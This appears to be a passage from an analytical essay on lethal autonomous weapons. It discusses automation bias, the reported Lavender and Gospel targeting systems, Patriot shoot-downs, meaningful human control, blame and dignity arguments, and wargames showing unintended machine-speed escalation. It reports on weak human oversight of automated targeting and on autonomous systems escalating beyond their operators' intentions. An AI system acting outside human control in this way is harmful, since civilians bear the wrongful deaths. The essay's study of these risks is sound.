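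They interpret this as people with a little knowledge overestimating how well they understand the technology. Skill at the task also mattered. Participants who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 percent for those who got all five right. Describing the AI as extensively tested made less difference, raising switching by just under two percentage points.

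These figures show how willing people were to change their answers, not how often they made mistakes, because they count changing a wrong answer on good advice the same as changing a right answer on bad advice. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice. When the adviser was described as well tested, people switched more often for the human analyst than for the AI, so their deference wasn't unique to machines.

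The study provides some evidence that knowledge of AI helps people use advice well. Among participants who did poorly in practice, accuracy at accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice rose from around 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased. But the researchers did not teach anyone about AI, so the more knowledgeable participants may have differed in other ways, such as experience with computers.

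Horowitz and Kahn argue that the general public is a reasonable stand-in for the relatively junior personnel who identify aircraft. That is plausible for the visual task but less so for the pressures soldiers face. Survey respondents were not in danger if they hesitated, and they had not been trained for months to trust the system. Soldiers might rely on a machine more because of that danger and training, or less if they had seen it fail.

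Another difference is that participants committed to an answer before they saw the recommendation, whereas a weapon's supervisor usually sees the machine's choice first and probably relies on it more. A targeting display could have operators enter their own judgement before it shows the detector's, at least when a few seconds' delay would not matter.

### Lavender and the twenty-second check

Automation bias can also affect decision-support systems, which propose targets but do not fire. Lavender, a database used by the Israeli army, ranks people by a risk score based on patterns such as phone calls, social media connections and frequent changes of address. The highest scorers may become targets for killing. Its companion, Gospel, proposes buildings and other structures. According to Wood and colleagues, Israel claims that a person must always approve an attack, and has compared the software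 to a glorified Excel sheet.

Wood and colleagues also note that most public information about Lavender comes from journalists who interviewed Israeli intelligence personnel. One of them, Yuval Abraham, reported in April 2024 that Lavender was wrong in about 10 percent of cases and that officers often spent only about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to check that it was a man. He relied on six unnamed intelligence officers. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

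Outsiders can't verify the 10 percent figure, which would depend on whom the army counted as a militant. The army's denial is not conclusive, though, because a ranked list can influence an officer's decision whether or not anyone calls it AI.

If Abraham's account is right, the check could remove women whom the system had marked by mistake, but not a man who had merely phoned a militant or moved house often. Many families move repeatedly during a bombing campaign, so an officer would need information from outside the database to tell a fugitive from a displaced civilian. If each check took half an hour instead of 20 seconds, an officer could approve two names an hour instead of 180, and an army would need 90 times as many officers to keep the same pace.

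A person still approves every target under such a procedure, so it is usually described as having a human in the loop. But an officer who checks only whether the target is a man will not notice when the machine has mistaken a male civilian for a fighter.

### When supervision works

Successful interventions are probably under-reported, because there is no wreckage to investigate when an operator correctly refuses a target. In one famous exception, in September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a satellite warning system's alert of five incoming American missiles was false. He thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launch. Petrov had an independent source of information, some idea of the system's weaknesses, and minutes to decide, and no weapon would fire automatically if he did nothing.

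The American army tried to give Patriot crews some of these advantages after 2003. Hawley reported in 2017 that training now included incidents like the two shoot-downs and taught trainees how to question the system's classifications. The army had also increased oversight of decisions to fire. But training was not much longer than before, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, similar mistakes still happened, especially when events departed from the script.

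Better displays should also help, although the clearest evidence comes from a ship's navigation system. In 2017 the American destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. According to *Machine Failing*, the crew had ignored the navigation system's alerts because the display was crowded and hard to interpret. When the navy later surveyed its crews, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls to touch screens. *Machine Failing* recommends that operators try software early, while developers can still change the design. This is sensible advice for targeting software, because an operator may have only seconds to find the one detail that shows a target is wrong.

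More human involvement can also lead to deaths. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* stresses that people prevent wrongful shoot-downs, but that the right balance between people and machines is hard to achieve. If dozens of ballistic missiles arrive at once, operators who insist on checking each one may let some through. Hawley accepts a high degree of automation in that situation, but objected to using it in airspace full of friendly aircraft. A battery could reasonably use automatic mode during a mass missile attack and semi-automatic mode an hour later, as long as everyone giving orders knew which mode it was in.

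### Deciding before launch

Some defenders of autonomous weapons argue against looking for human control in the last moment before a strike. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, holds that people exercise control most effectively over the entire targeting process. A commentary in War on the Rocks, an American national security publication, emphasises the judgement of those who authorise force before a weapon is deployed. It predicts that autonomous weapons will become more important in the Indo-Pacific, where American forces may have to fight without reliable communications.

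On this view, a commander who sends a drone to attack only tanks, within an area of two square kilometres and during the next ten minutes, has made a real decision even if nobody approves each shot. The commander may have had hours to study the area, consult other intelligence and ask a lawyer. That could be better supervision than an operator can provide with six seconds and a blurred picture.

The argument is strong when the target is distinctive, the area small and the time short. It weakens as any of these limits loosens, because the commander's information goes out of date. A civilian truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in ten minutes, so a road that was empty at launch may not be empty when the drone arrives. People can also set the wrong limits. In the Zaporizhzhia attack, people had chosen the petrol station in advance, and three people died near it.

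Commanders also need test results for the terrain and weather they have chosen, or they can't judge what the weapon will hit there. Strict limits set in advance can help supervision by leaving fewer mistakes for an operator to catch. But if the link to the operator is cut, the limits have to be strict enough without supervision.

### Control or judgement?

Many campaigners and states call for "meaningful human control" over weapons, whereas the Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon that nobody can stop after launch fits the Pentagon's wording more easily, because a commander can exercise judgement beforehand. "Control" suggests that someone can still influence the weapon after launch, although some who call for meaningful human control accept that strict limits on area, time and targets can provide it.

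In practice, people can have control without being able to exercise much judgement, and the reverse. The crew that destroyed the Tornado could have held its fire, so it had control in the ordinary sense, but had little information on which to base a judgement. A commander who carefully plans an attack by a drone without a radio link exercises judgement but can't act on anything learned after launch, such as that civilians have entered the area.

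Neither phrase specifies how much time a supervisor needs, how many weapons one person may watch, or what information must come from outside the system. This flexibility is partly deliberate, since a ship under missile attack and a drone over a town need different rules. But Patriot's history shows that a vague standard may achieve little. Hawley writes that for roughly 20 years, American air-defence systems had to operate under "positive human control", a requirement that nobody clearly defined. In his experience, it had little effect on how the systems were designed or used, and officials considered it met even if there was little more than a person at the console.

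A more useful standard would measure how many of the machine's mistakes supervisors catch. Armed forces could insert known false targets into long exercises, with realistic workloads and lost communication links, and count how many the crews reject. They would also need to count the real targets that crews reject, since a crew could catch every false target by rejecting everything.

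## Is it wrong to let a machine decide to kill?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks that if testing and supervision worked so well that an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians than soldiers would, armed forces would have a moral reason to use it. Several philosophers and lawyers think using it would still be wrong. They object that nobody could fairly be blamed for its wrongful killings, that nobody would have weighed its victims' lives, or that a machine cannot kill for the right reasons. These objections are much stronger against a drone that hunts people across a district than against one that people send after tanks in a small area.

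### Would machines commit fewer crimes than soldiers?

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin argues that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. People at war commit crimes partly out of fear, anger and revenge, and training does not reliably prevent this. Engineers can build a machine that has none of these emotions and no need to protect itself. Arkin expects machines to make mistakes, but fewer than people make, and concludes that the technology is worth pursuing because better compliance with the laws of war would save civilians.

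His evidence includes a 2006 report by the Surgeon General's office on American soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 percent said they had mistreated noncombatants, which meant damaging property or hitting or kicking someone when it wasn't necessary. Seventeen percent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to report mistreating noncombatants as those with low levels.

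These figures support the claim that emotion contributes to crimes, although the angriest troops may also have seen the worst fighting. They are weaker evidence about unlawful killing, because the 10 percent covers hitting people and damaging property. The report also found that 45 percent of soldiers and 60 percent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant. *Warfare* describes them as troops who "would not report" it, but some may have been unsure.

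Arkin suggests that robots could watch the soldiers they work with and report crimes. That is a good idea, but an unarmed robot with a camera could do it. He also expects robots to have better sensors and to combine information from more sources, which could help a human operator just as much. A remote pilot is in no more danger than a machine and has no need to shoot first. The main reasons to remove the person altogether are the machine's speed and its lack of emotion.

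Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, accepted part of Arkin's case in a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council. A frightened soldier who meets a stranger may shoot at once, whereas a robot could move closer and fire only if the stranger fired first. This would make it easier to tell fighters from civilians, since someone who shoots at a military robot is usually a fighter. But this example, Arkin's most persuasive, doesn't fit the attack drones now used in Ukraine, which destroy themselves when they strike and so can't wait for the other side to shoot.

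Arkin's argument also depends on robots recognizing their targets correctly. His list of "daunting problems remaining" includes software that can tell combatants from noncombatants better than people can. Without it, the lack of emotion is little help, because a machine that feels no anger will still kill a farmer it mistakes for a fighter. Arkin also hopes that robots will avoid "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress make new information fit what they already believe. He thinks it contributed to the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. But a detector that has learned to associate muddy tracks with tanks can make a similar mistake without being under stress.

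Soldiers' emotions can also protect civilians. Arkin lists the reasons why people kill civilians in war, which include revenge but also profit, punishing a population and strategic usefulness, and points out that such thinking is alien to AI. But commanders and governments can think this way, and a machine would carry out their orders without disgust or pity. Arkin himself cites a famous claim that only 15 percent of American soldiers interviewed in the Second World War had fired at enemy positions during an engagement. Historians have disputed that figure, but if many soldiers are reluctant to kill, an army of machines would also lack that reluctance.

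Arkin's case is therefore strongest for an army that wants to obey the law and whose soldiers sometimes lose control. It is much weaker for a government that orders atrocities, since some human soldiers might refuse to carry them out.

### Who is to blame?

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an aircraft, directed by artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The machine has made no error. It knows what it is doing and has a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would be charged with a war crime. Sparrow's argument about the machine runs as follows:

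1. An army can fight justly only if there is someone it would be fair to hold responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. When an autonomous weapon kills wrongly, there is no such person.
3. It is therefore wrong to use autonomous weapons in war.

He argues that the least respect an army owes its enemies is to have someone answer for killing them. Otherwise, it treats them "like vermin". He also holds that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that wars include accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible.

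The programmers seem to escape blame for two reasons. If they warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, the buyers took on the risk. And if the weapon learns from experience, it may do things that its programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Sparrow argues that the more autonomous a weapon is, the less fair it is to punish the commander who sent it for the weapon's choices. If the machine really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders influence what it does but don't determine it.

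Sparrow thinks we could hold the machine itself responsible only if we could punish it, which would require it to be able to suffer. Dismantling a robot would hardly satisfy a victim's family. If engineers did build a machine whose suffering mattered to us, it would be a moral person, and sending it to die in place of a soldier would gain nothing.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but cannot be held fully responsible for them. An army that uses these weapons must either hold nobody responsible for the deaths they cause or blame an officer for something the officer could not control.

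Sparrow's argument applies to few existing weapons. It concerns a machine that has something like beliefs, desires and values, and revises them as it learns. He grants that using a merely unpredictable weapon is like firing long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the attack remains responsible if a shell lands in the wrong place. The drones used in Ukraine have no aims of their own, and their training normally ends before launch. By Sparrow's reasoning, the officers who launch them are responsible for what the drones hit.

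He also saw that requiring human approval might not solve the problem. If a pilot relies on a computer to identify a target and the computer is wrong, it is unclear how much the pilot is to blame. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was in a similar position, as is an officer who approves a name from Lavender in 20 seconds.

### Answering for an error rate

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject the comparison between autonomous weapons and child soldiers. Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, abducted children and armed them, and nobody doubts that he is responsible for the deaths they caused. Giving a weapon to someone who isn't competent to use it is negligent, like letting a learner driver drive alone. If a machine is nearly capable of deciding for itself, the people who arm it are still to blame for what it does.

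For less sophisticated machines, Simpson and Müller borrow from engineering the idea of a tolerance level, the reliability a system ought to have given its benefits, the cost of improving it and who bears the risk. A bridge, for example, might have to carry five-tonne vehicles and survive moderate earthquakes. If it collapses, the builder is to blame if there was too much sand in the concrete, or a driver if he ignored the weight limit. For an autonomous weapon, public authorities would have to set and enforce the tolerance level, engineers would have to meet it, and commanders would have to use the weapon only within its stated limits.

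But if everyone does their duty, nobody may be to blame for some deaths, as when an exceptional flood destroys a sound bridge. Suppose the tolerance level allowed a weapon to attack one noncombatant for every 100 combatants. Simpson and Müller accept that if the weapon met this standard, nobody would be to blame for those noncombatants' deaths. Someone might still owe compensation, as a drug company might for a rare side effect of a useful medicine. Simpson and Müller therefore narrow Sparrow's responsibility gap and argue that what remains is tolerable.

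They set two conditions for this. The weapon must put the enemy's noncombatants at less risk than an all-human army would, and the risk must be as low as is technologically feasible. They argue from how risk is shared, adapting an example from the philosopher James Lenman. Suppose 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so that 40 are expected to die. The table compares two ways of reducing that number.

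| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Protect most people at the expense of a few | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Protect everyone, but unequally | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Protecting most people at the expense of a few is objectionable because a million people face five times their original risk for the sake of others. The other policy makes everyone safer. Simpson and Müller think a good autonomous weapon would resemble this second policy, because the soldiers it replaces would face no risk and the enemy's noncombatants would face less than before.

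Learned targeting could invalidate this comparison even if it lowered the average risk. If a model mistakes one design of bus for an army vehicle, the people on those buses may be in more danger than they would be from soldiers, while everyone else is safer. An army that knew about the fault and used the weapon anyway would be making most people safer by putting a few in more danger. Armies would therefore have to check the risk to identifiable groups as well as the average.

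The requirement to make the risk as low as feasible also forbids removing an operator who has a working link to the weapon and enough time and information to catch some of its mistakes. And an army can't claim to meet either condition if it doesn't know how often its weapon attacks the wrong people. Simpson and Müller's reply works well for a weapon with a measured error rate, but few armed forces have published one. If the rate is unknown because nobody did enough testing, the people who skipped the testing are to blame.

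### When nobody intended the crime

Convicting someone of a war crime is harder than blaming them morally. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, generally requires that the accused meant to cause the harm or knew it would happen in the ordinary course of events. *Warfare* describes the worry that a machine has no guilty mind (*mens rea*), so criminal law has nothing to deter. The entry replies that the person who switched the machine on is a better candidate for punishment.

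That works if a commander launches a weapon to kill civilians, because the commander has the intent and the machine is only the means. It is much less clear if the commander hopes that no civilians will die. Suppose a weapon wrongly attacks one in every 100 noncombatants it encounters, and it will encounter 300. The chance that it attacks at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. The commander cannot know who will die but can be almost certain that someone will.

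A prosecutor could argue that a commander who knew the weapon's error rate knew it would sometimes hit civilians. The defence could reply that shelling near a town carries similar risks and that the law permits some incidental harm. Some international tribunals have accepted recklessness as enough to convict someone of unlawful attacks on civilians, which would make the prosecutor's case easier. But a law that punishes only knowledge gives commanders a reason not to learn the error rate, since a commander who never learned it might have a better defence.

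Commanders can also be guilty of crimes their subordinates commit, if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. This doctrine is hard to apply to machines because it requires a subordinate who commits a crime. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) points out that a machine can only malfunction or make mistakes. Heyns also doubted that commanders would understand the programming well enough to make criminal liability fair. Victims could try suing the manufacturer instead, but they would usually have to sue in a foreign country and often couldn't afford to.

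One way to close the gap is to decide who is responsible before the weapon is used. *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) proposes that someone accept the blame in advance in exchange for the prestige of a high office. The victims' families would then have someone to hold responsible, and the office-holder would have a strong reason to reject an unreliable weapon. But accepting the blame wouldn't make that person guilty, just as agreeing to pay for a neighbour's broken window doesn't mean you broke it.

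In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke places responsibility on the chain of command instead. This is closer to how armies already work. The inquiry into the F/A-18 shoot-down, for example, faulted both an officer and the army. The danger is that responsibility is spread so thinly that nobody faces serious consequences.

Heyns's report also suggested recording every lethal attack and reviewing the footage afterwards. If the attacking drone has no radio link and explodes, the army would need a second drone to film the strike. That would add cost, but it should be possible, since some armies already film their successful strikes for publicity.

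### Does learning make the gap wider?

With many complex weapons, it is unclear who is to blame when something goes wrong. Thousands of people may work on a missile, and no single person understands all of it. Blame was hard to assign even for the Patriot shoot-downs, which involved no machine learning.

Learning makes it harder to find out what went wrong. In the Tornado case, investigators could identify the faulty criteria in the software. If a learned detector mistook an ambulance for an army truck, they might find no faulty line of code. They might suspect a gap in the training images, but the images could have come from several companies, and the original model from volunteers on the internet. If the developer had retrained the model since the attack, investigators would also need the old version.

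This is a gap in the evidence more than in morality. Developers can narrow it by keeping every version of the model, a record of its training data and the results of its tests. The weapon's opacity doesn't excuse the people who use it either, because ignorance excuses only someone who had no reasonable way to avoid it. A commander who knows that nobody can predict a weapon's mistakes has a reason not to launch it near civilians.

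A weapon that kept learning during the war would be closer to the one Sparrow imagined, because it could come to behave in ways its makers had never tested. But someone would still have chosen to let it keep learning.

### Does someone have to weigh each death?

Heyns also raised an objection that would apply even if the weapon never hit a civilian and everyone knew who was responsible. On this view, a human being must make the decision to kill and bear the moral cost of each life lost, which a machine cannot do. It is therefore wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill, and both enemy soldiers and civilians can object to it. JURIST's *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics* (2013) quotes Heyns as saying that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have power over human life and death.

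*On Banning Autonomous Lethal Systems* (Asaro, 2012) argues that individuals and states have a duty not to delegate the use of lethal force to an automated process unless people have determined that it is morally and legally legitimate "in each and every case". Heyns's report drew a comparison with the courts, noting that people let machines judge whether a tennis ball was out but not whether a defendant is guilty, and that legal systems avoid trying people in their absence.

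An obvious objection is that war has never worked like a court, which considers each person individually. A gunner who fires at a map reference 20 kilometres away doesn't consider the individuals there and may never learn who they were. The crew of a long-range missile sees only coordinates, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins acknowledge in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that critics have struggled to explain why being killed by a machine is worse than being killed by a person, and ask whether the same concerns apply to long-distance weapons that people guide.

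Human involvement also doesn't guarantee much reflection. *Crimes of Dispassion*, by Renic and Schwarz, begins with Claude Eatherly, an American pilot who felt immense guilt over his fairly minor part in the bombing of Hiroshima. Eatherly bore a moral burden, but it came too late to help anyone in the city. *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) challenges the claim that the decision to kill requires a combatant who suffers psychologically and risks sacrifice.

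Artillery is a better example for defenders of autonomous weapons than landmines, because most states have banned anti-personnel mines. Sparrow objects to such mines partly because nobody takes responsibility for deciding who dies. An officer who orders an artillery bombardment usually has some idea who is at the target and why it should be attacked now. A commander who sends a drone after tanks in a small area for a few minutes makes much the same kind of decision. But if the commander releases drones to hunt people with rifles across a district for a day, the people who die may have arrived long after anyone thought about the area, so the commander has not made that kind of decision.

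The duty Asaro describes depends on whether a "case" means each person killed or each attack. Most artillery fire would violate the duty on the first reading. On the second, many uses of autonomous weapons would satisfy it, as long as the attack is limited to a small area, a short time and a specific target. The second reading is more plausible, and on that reading the dignity argument supports limits on how the weapons are used.

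Learned targeting of people raises one concern that artillery does not. A shell kills whoever is near where it lands, but a drone with learned targeting picks out a particular person because they resemble the people in its training images. It seems reasonable to expect someone to consider a person before a weapon singles them out for death. It is harder to say how much weight this expectation should have. Suppose a farmer near a trench would have a 10 percent chance of dying in a bombardment and a 1 percent chance of being killed by a drone that picks its own targets. If dignity always came first, as Heyns's report implies, the army would have to choose the bombardment, even though the farmer would surely prefer the drone.

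Simpson and Müller reply that what people find disrespectful depends partly on convention. They expect people to get used to autonomous weapons, as they got used to artillery and supermarket self-checkouts. This is the weakest part of their case. People have got used to many things that were wrong, and people targeted by a drone, unlike shoppers who can choose another till, have no say in whether the practice becomes normal.

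Sparrow later concluded in *Robots and Respect* that the case for treating autonomous weapons as evil in themselves is weaker than some critics have claimed, but still strong enough to justify a ban. The farmer's choice suggests that this case counts against using a weapon, but does not outweigh a large and well-measured reduction in civilian deaths.

### Can a machine kill for the right reasons?

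In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser looked for an objection to autonomous weapons that would still hold if the technology improved and would not also apply to driverless cars. They made two arguments, which *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) and *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* both criticise.

One argument against letting a machine decide to kill is that the decision requires moral judgment, which a computer cannot exercise. According to this argument, a computer can only follow rules, and moral judgment cannot be reduced to rules because every rule has exceptions that take judgment to recognise.

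This is a serious problem for the kind of machine Arkin had in mind. He wanted to translate the laws of war into a formal logic that a robot could apply, and he listed that translation among the unsolved problems. It is difficult because the legal rule of proportionality, as Heyns's report notes, relies on ideas such as common sense, good faith and what a reasonable commander would do.

Learned systems seem to escape the argument, because nobody has to write the rules. Suppose experienced officers and lawyers judged 50,000 recorded scenes, marking each one "attack" or "hold fire". A network could learn to imitate their answers even if none of them could explain their reasoning. The computer would still be following instructions, but the instructions would be for arithmetic on pixels, not moral rules. So even if moral judgment can't be written down, a machine might still be able to copy its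 results.

Learning answers the philosophical objection, but most of the practical difficulty remains. Judges would disagree about the hardest scenes, and the recordings might leave out what mattered most, such as a promise of safe passage made an hour earlier. Exceptions to moral rules are also often unusual events, and a learned model is least reliable in situations unlike its training examples. The network would be harder to inspect than Arkin's formal rules, which a lawyer could read and dispute.

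The other argument is about motives. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think most people would be uneasy about sending a soldier to war if he didn't care at all about the people he killed. They think this unease would remain even if he obeyed every law of war and never made a mistake, because he would not be acting for the right reasons. A machine cannot act for moral reasons either, so relying on autonomous weapons would be like choosing to fight with such soldiers. Purves and his colleagues consider this a strong reason against autonomous weapons, but one that could be outweighed if the weapons were much better than soldiers at avoiding wrongful deaths.

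The comparison assumes that the machine makes the decision. We don't object to a bullet for lacking moral reasons, because the reasons that matter are those of the person who fired it. MacIntosh (2017) argues that deploying a robot is ethically much like deploying a soldier, since both are agents whom we authorise to act without controlling them directly. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects both MacIntosh's argument and Sparrow's, and holds that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. Critics do seem inconsistent in treating the machine as enough of an agent to take a decision away from people but not enough of one to be held responsible for it.

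For the weapons that exist now, it makes more sense to ask about the reasons of the people who use them. A commander who sends a drone to destroy a tank that is shelling a village has a good reason for the attack. If the drone instead targets someone the commander never considered, that reason may not apply to them. The objection about motives, like the one about dignity, therefore depends on how closely a human decision matches what the weapon does.

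### What a perfect detector would not fix

Suppose engineers built a detector that never mistook a civilian for a fighter and recognised every attempt to surrender. This would remove the main practical objection to Arkin's proposal and leave far fewer wrongful deaths for anyone to answer for. Anyone who still opposed the weapon would need a reason unrelated to accuracy. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* recommends putting human dignity first, which would provide one such reason.

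Even if a weapon recognized targets better, only limits on where, when and against whom armies use it could ensure that someone had thought about the people it killed. Better recognition also would not give the machine moral reasons, although this matters less if the people who launch it have good ones. Assigning blame for the remaining mistakes would depend on laws, records and honest testing, which engineers can support but cannot replace.

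A perfect detector would make it easier for a government to kill a particular group of people. The government could put that group in the target profile, and the weapon would find them more reliably than any soldier. The government would also rely less on soldiers, who can refuse, desert or testify afterwards.

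## Do autonomous weapons make war more likely or harder to stop?

A weapon that killed fewer civilians in each battle could still kill more overall if it led to more battles. Critics fear that governments will use force more readily when they risk no soldiers, that opposing weapons will react to each other before anyone can intervene, and that cheap copies will reach armed groups and repressive governments. The evidence is strongest for the first fear, though it comes mostly from remotely piloted drones. Escalation at machine speed has happened in a wargame but not, as far as is publicly known, in a real crisis.

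### Does sparing soldiers make force cheaper?

Governments hesitate to go to war partly because voters and families object when soldiers die. A government that can send machines has less reason to hesitate. Heyns warned in 2013 that war might stop being a last resort. According to Velez-Green, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns for a ban, put this fear at the top of the concerns in its original mission statement.

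Remotely piloted drones already spare soldiers, so research on them is a fair test of this argument. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) asked national security professionals to respond to crises in which either a drone or a crewed aircraft was shot down, and checked the results with a survey experiment. He argues that drones lead states to use force more often but help limit escalation. His book *The Remote Revolution* (2025) adds that drones can gather intelligence that averts a conflict, and that a drone attack offends the target state's honour less.

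Recent events are consistent with both parts of his argument. Russia frequently flew drones into NATO territory in 2025 (Dizikes, 2025, *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*), and the flights did not lead to a war with the alliance.

A review published by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) objects that Lin-Greenberg describes drone incidents as more frequent but less escalatory without judging whether total violence rises or falls. If drones caused four times as many incidents, each would have to be less than a quarter as likely to lead to war for the overall risk of war to fall. The review also points out that his systematic case studies stop in May 2022.

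Using robots may increase public support for war less than critics assume. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2023), a doctoral dissertation, found that using robots had no significant effect on Russians' support for a military intervention in an imagined scenario. Moral arguments influenced them most. But the dissertation tested one scenario in one country, and Russia's leaders depend less on public support than elected governments do.

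None of this research isolates the effect of autonomy. A drone pilot is already out of danger, so removing the pilot saves no further lives on the attacker's side. But a government that doesn't have to train a pilot for every drone can attack on a larger scale with few people. There is moderate evidence that uncrewed weapons make states more willing to use force, weak evidence that they cause more wars, and hardly any evidence about what autonomy adds to either effect.

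### Could automatic guns prevent a war?

Velez-Green argues that on the Korean border, autonomous weapons would have the opposite effect. His argument runs as follows:

1. Leaders often start wars because they expect to gain from fighting and think they can win.
2. A stronger defence makes defeat more likely, and losing a war you started is usually worse than leaving things as they were.
3. Sentry guns strengthen the defence because they don't get tired, bored or frightened, and they raise the alarm sooner than human guards.
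4. Guns that can fire without approval strengthen it further, because operators can't approve shots quickly enough if attackers come in waves or in several places at once.
5. North Korea is therefore less likely to attack.

The points about why leaders start wars apply to any weapon, and the one about tireless guards applies equally to remote-controlled guns. Much of the benefit of such guards therefore doesn't require autonomy. Automatic fire matters most in a sudden mass attack, when South Korea would have to hold the whole border until reinforcements arrived, with Seoul only 35 miles to the south.

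Faster fire helps to keep the peace only if the weapon can't be used to invade. A fixed gun with a range of 800 metres threatens only people who come near it. A drone that searches for vehicles 100 miles away could help repel an invasion or start one, and a neighbour who can't tell which its owner intends may strike first. Velez-Green accepts this limit, so he wants defensive robots to be stationary and short-ranged, and he warns that governments could describe offensive weapons as defensive. His argument therefore doesn't apply to the attack drones used in Ukraine.

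Deterrence also requires the enemy to know about the weapon. Yet by Velez-Green's own account, neither Samsung nor South Korea could admit that it can fire automatically. Press reports may have convinced North Korea anyway, but a government cannot easily threaten to use a capability it publicly denies having.

In *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, Sacks (2023) imagines a naval blockade by uncrewed weapons that attack any foreign vessel or aircraft within a set distance. The result depends on whether the weapons behave predictably and whether the defender has convinced the attacker that they will fire.

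| | The attacker has received the warning | The attacker has not |
|---|---|---|
| **The weapons are predictable** | Tripwire deterrence: both sides know what will happen | Single-side uncertainty: the attacker has to guess |
| **The weapons are unpredictable** | Tripwire bluff: the attacker believes in a line that may not hold | Brinkmanship deterrence: neither side knows what will happen |

Sacks considers tripwire deterrence the most stable kind. A weapon with learned targeting would qualify as a tripwire only if its owner had tested it thoroughly in conditions like those it would face. Such testing is hard to do, and even harder to prove to an enemy without revealing how the weapon works.

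Soldiers can also deter an attack because killing them would bring their country into the war. Sacks gives the example of the American brigade sent to West Berlin in 1961. Machines may deter attacks less well, since a government can lose a hundred of them without feeling obliged to respond. The argument that automatic border guns deter attacks is coherent, but there is no direct evidence for it, because South Korea probably never put the SGR-A1 into regular service.

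### Escalation at machine speed

If opposing forces both use autonomous weapons, each side's machines may react to the other's within seconds. A collision or false alarm could grow into a battle before any leader hears about it. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists such "flash wars" among the common fears about military AI. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, compare them to the stock-market crash of May 2010, when trading programs helped push some shares down to one cent before prices recovered within minutes. Missile strikes could not be reversed the way exchanges cancelled many of the worst trades after the crash.

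Whether a fight between autonomous weapons escalates depends on their rules for responding, not on speed alone, though speed determines whether anyone has time to change those rules. If one drone opens fire and every drone that fires draws in two more within ten seconds, 1,024 drones join in the tenth round, 100 seconds after the start. If only half of the drones that fire draw in another one, the fighting stops after an average of two drones have fired.

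The best-known test is a RAND wargame described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020). Yuna Wong, the lead author, explained the design in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China was the dominant regional power, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance it. Every side had AI and autonomous weapons, and players gave their weapons more or less autonomy to show how determined they were.

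The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. The fighting went on to kill people, and Wong said "it was a different game after that". Her team had wondered whether anyone would care much if robots destroyed one another. The study also suggests that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines are likely to be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis.

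RAND calls the work exploratory and recommends games with other scenarios. One game can show that a chain of events is plausible but not how likely it is, and the result depends heavily on how the designers expect autonomous weapons to behave. The finding about using autonomy as a signal is particularly useful because such signaling gives leaders a reason to loosen control at the most dangerous moment.

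*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger and more controlled game. The researchers divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams, which advised the American president during a confrontation between an aircraft carrier group and Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. Each team first recommended rules for using a new AI weapon. The researchers randomly described the weapon as more or less accurate and its crew as well or poorly trained. They then told every team that the president had used the weapon and that a misfire had killed Chinese militia members.

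China's reaction had a significant effect on the teams' choices, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training did not. With only 48 teams, the game could have missed a moderate effect. Teams that had been aggressive before the accident took aggressive action afterwards 94 percent of the time, and so did 65 percent of the teams that had earlier chosen calming actions. The experts had time to talk, so the game tested how people respond to a machine's mistake rather than how machines respond to each other. The results suggest that even a single misfire can be dangerous if the other side reacts aggressively.

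States can reduce the risk without waiting for an agreement. Breaking Defense (2024) reported on a game run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, an American research centre, which examined safety rules for uncrewed aircraft and vessels. The participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt such rules even if China refused or broke them, because clearer behaviour by one side alone makes accidents less likely.

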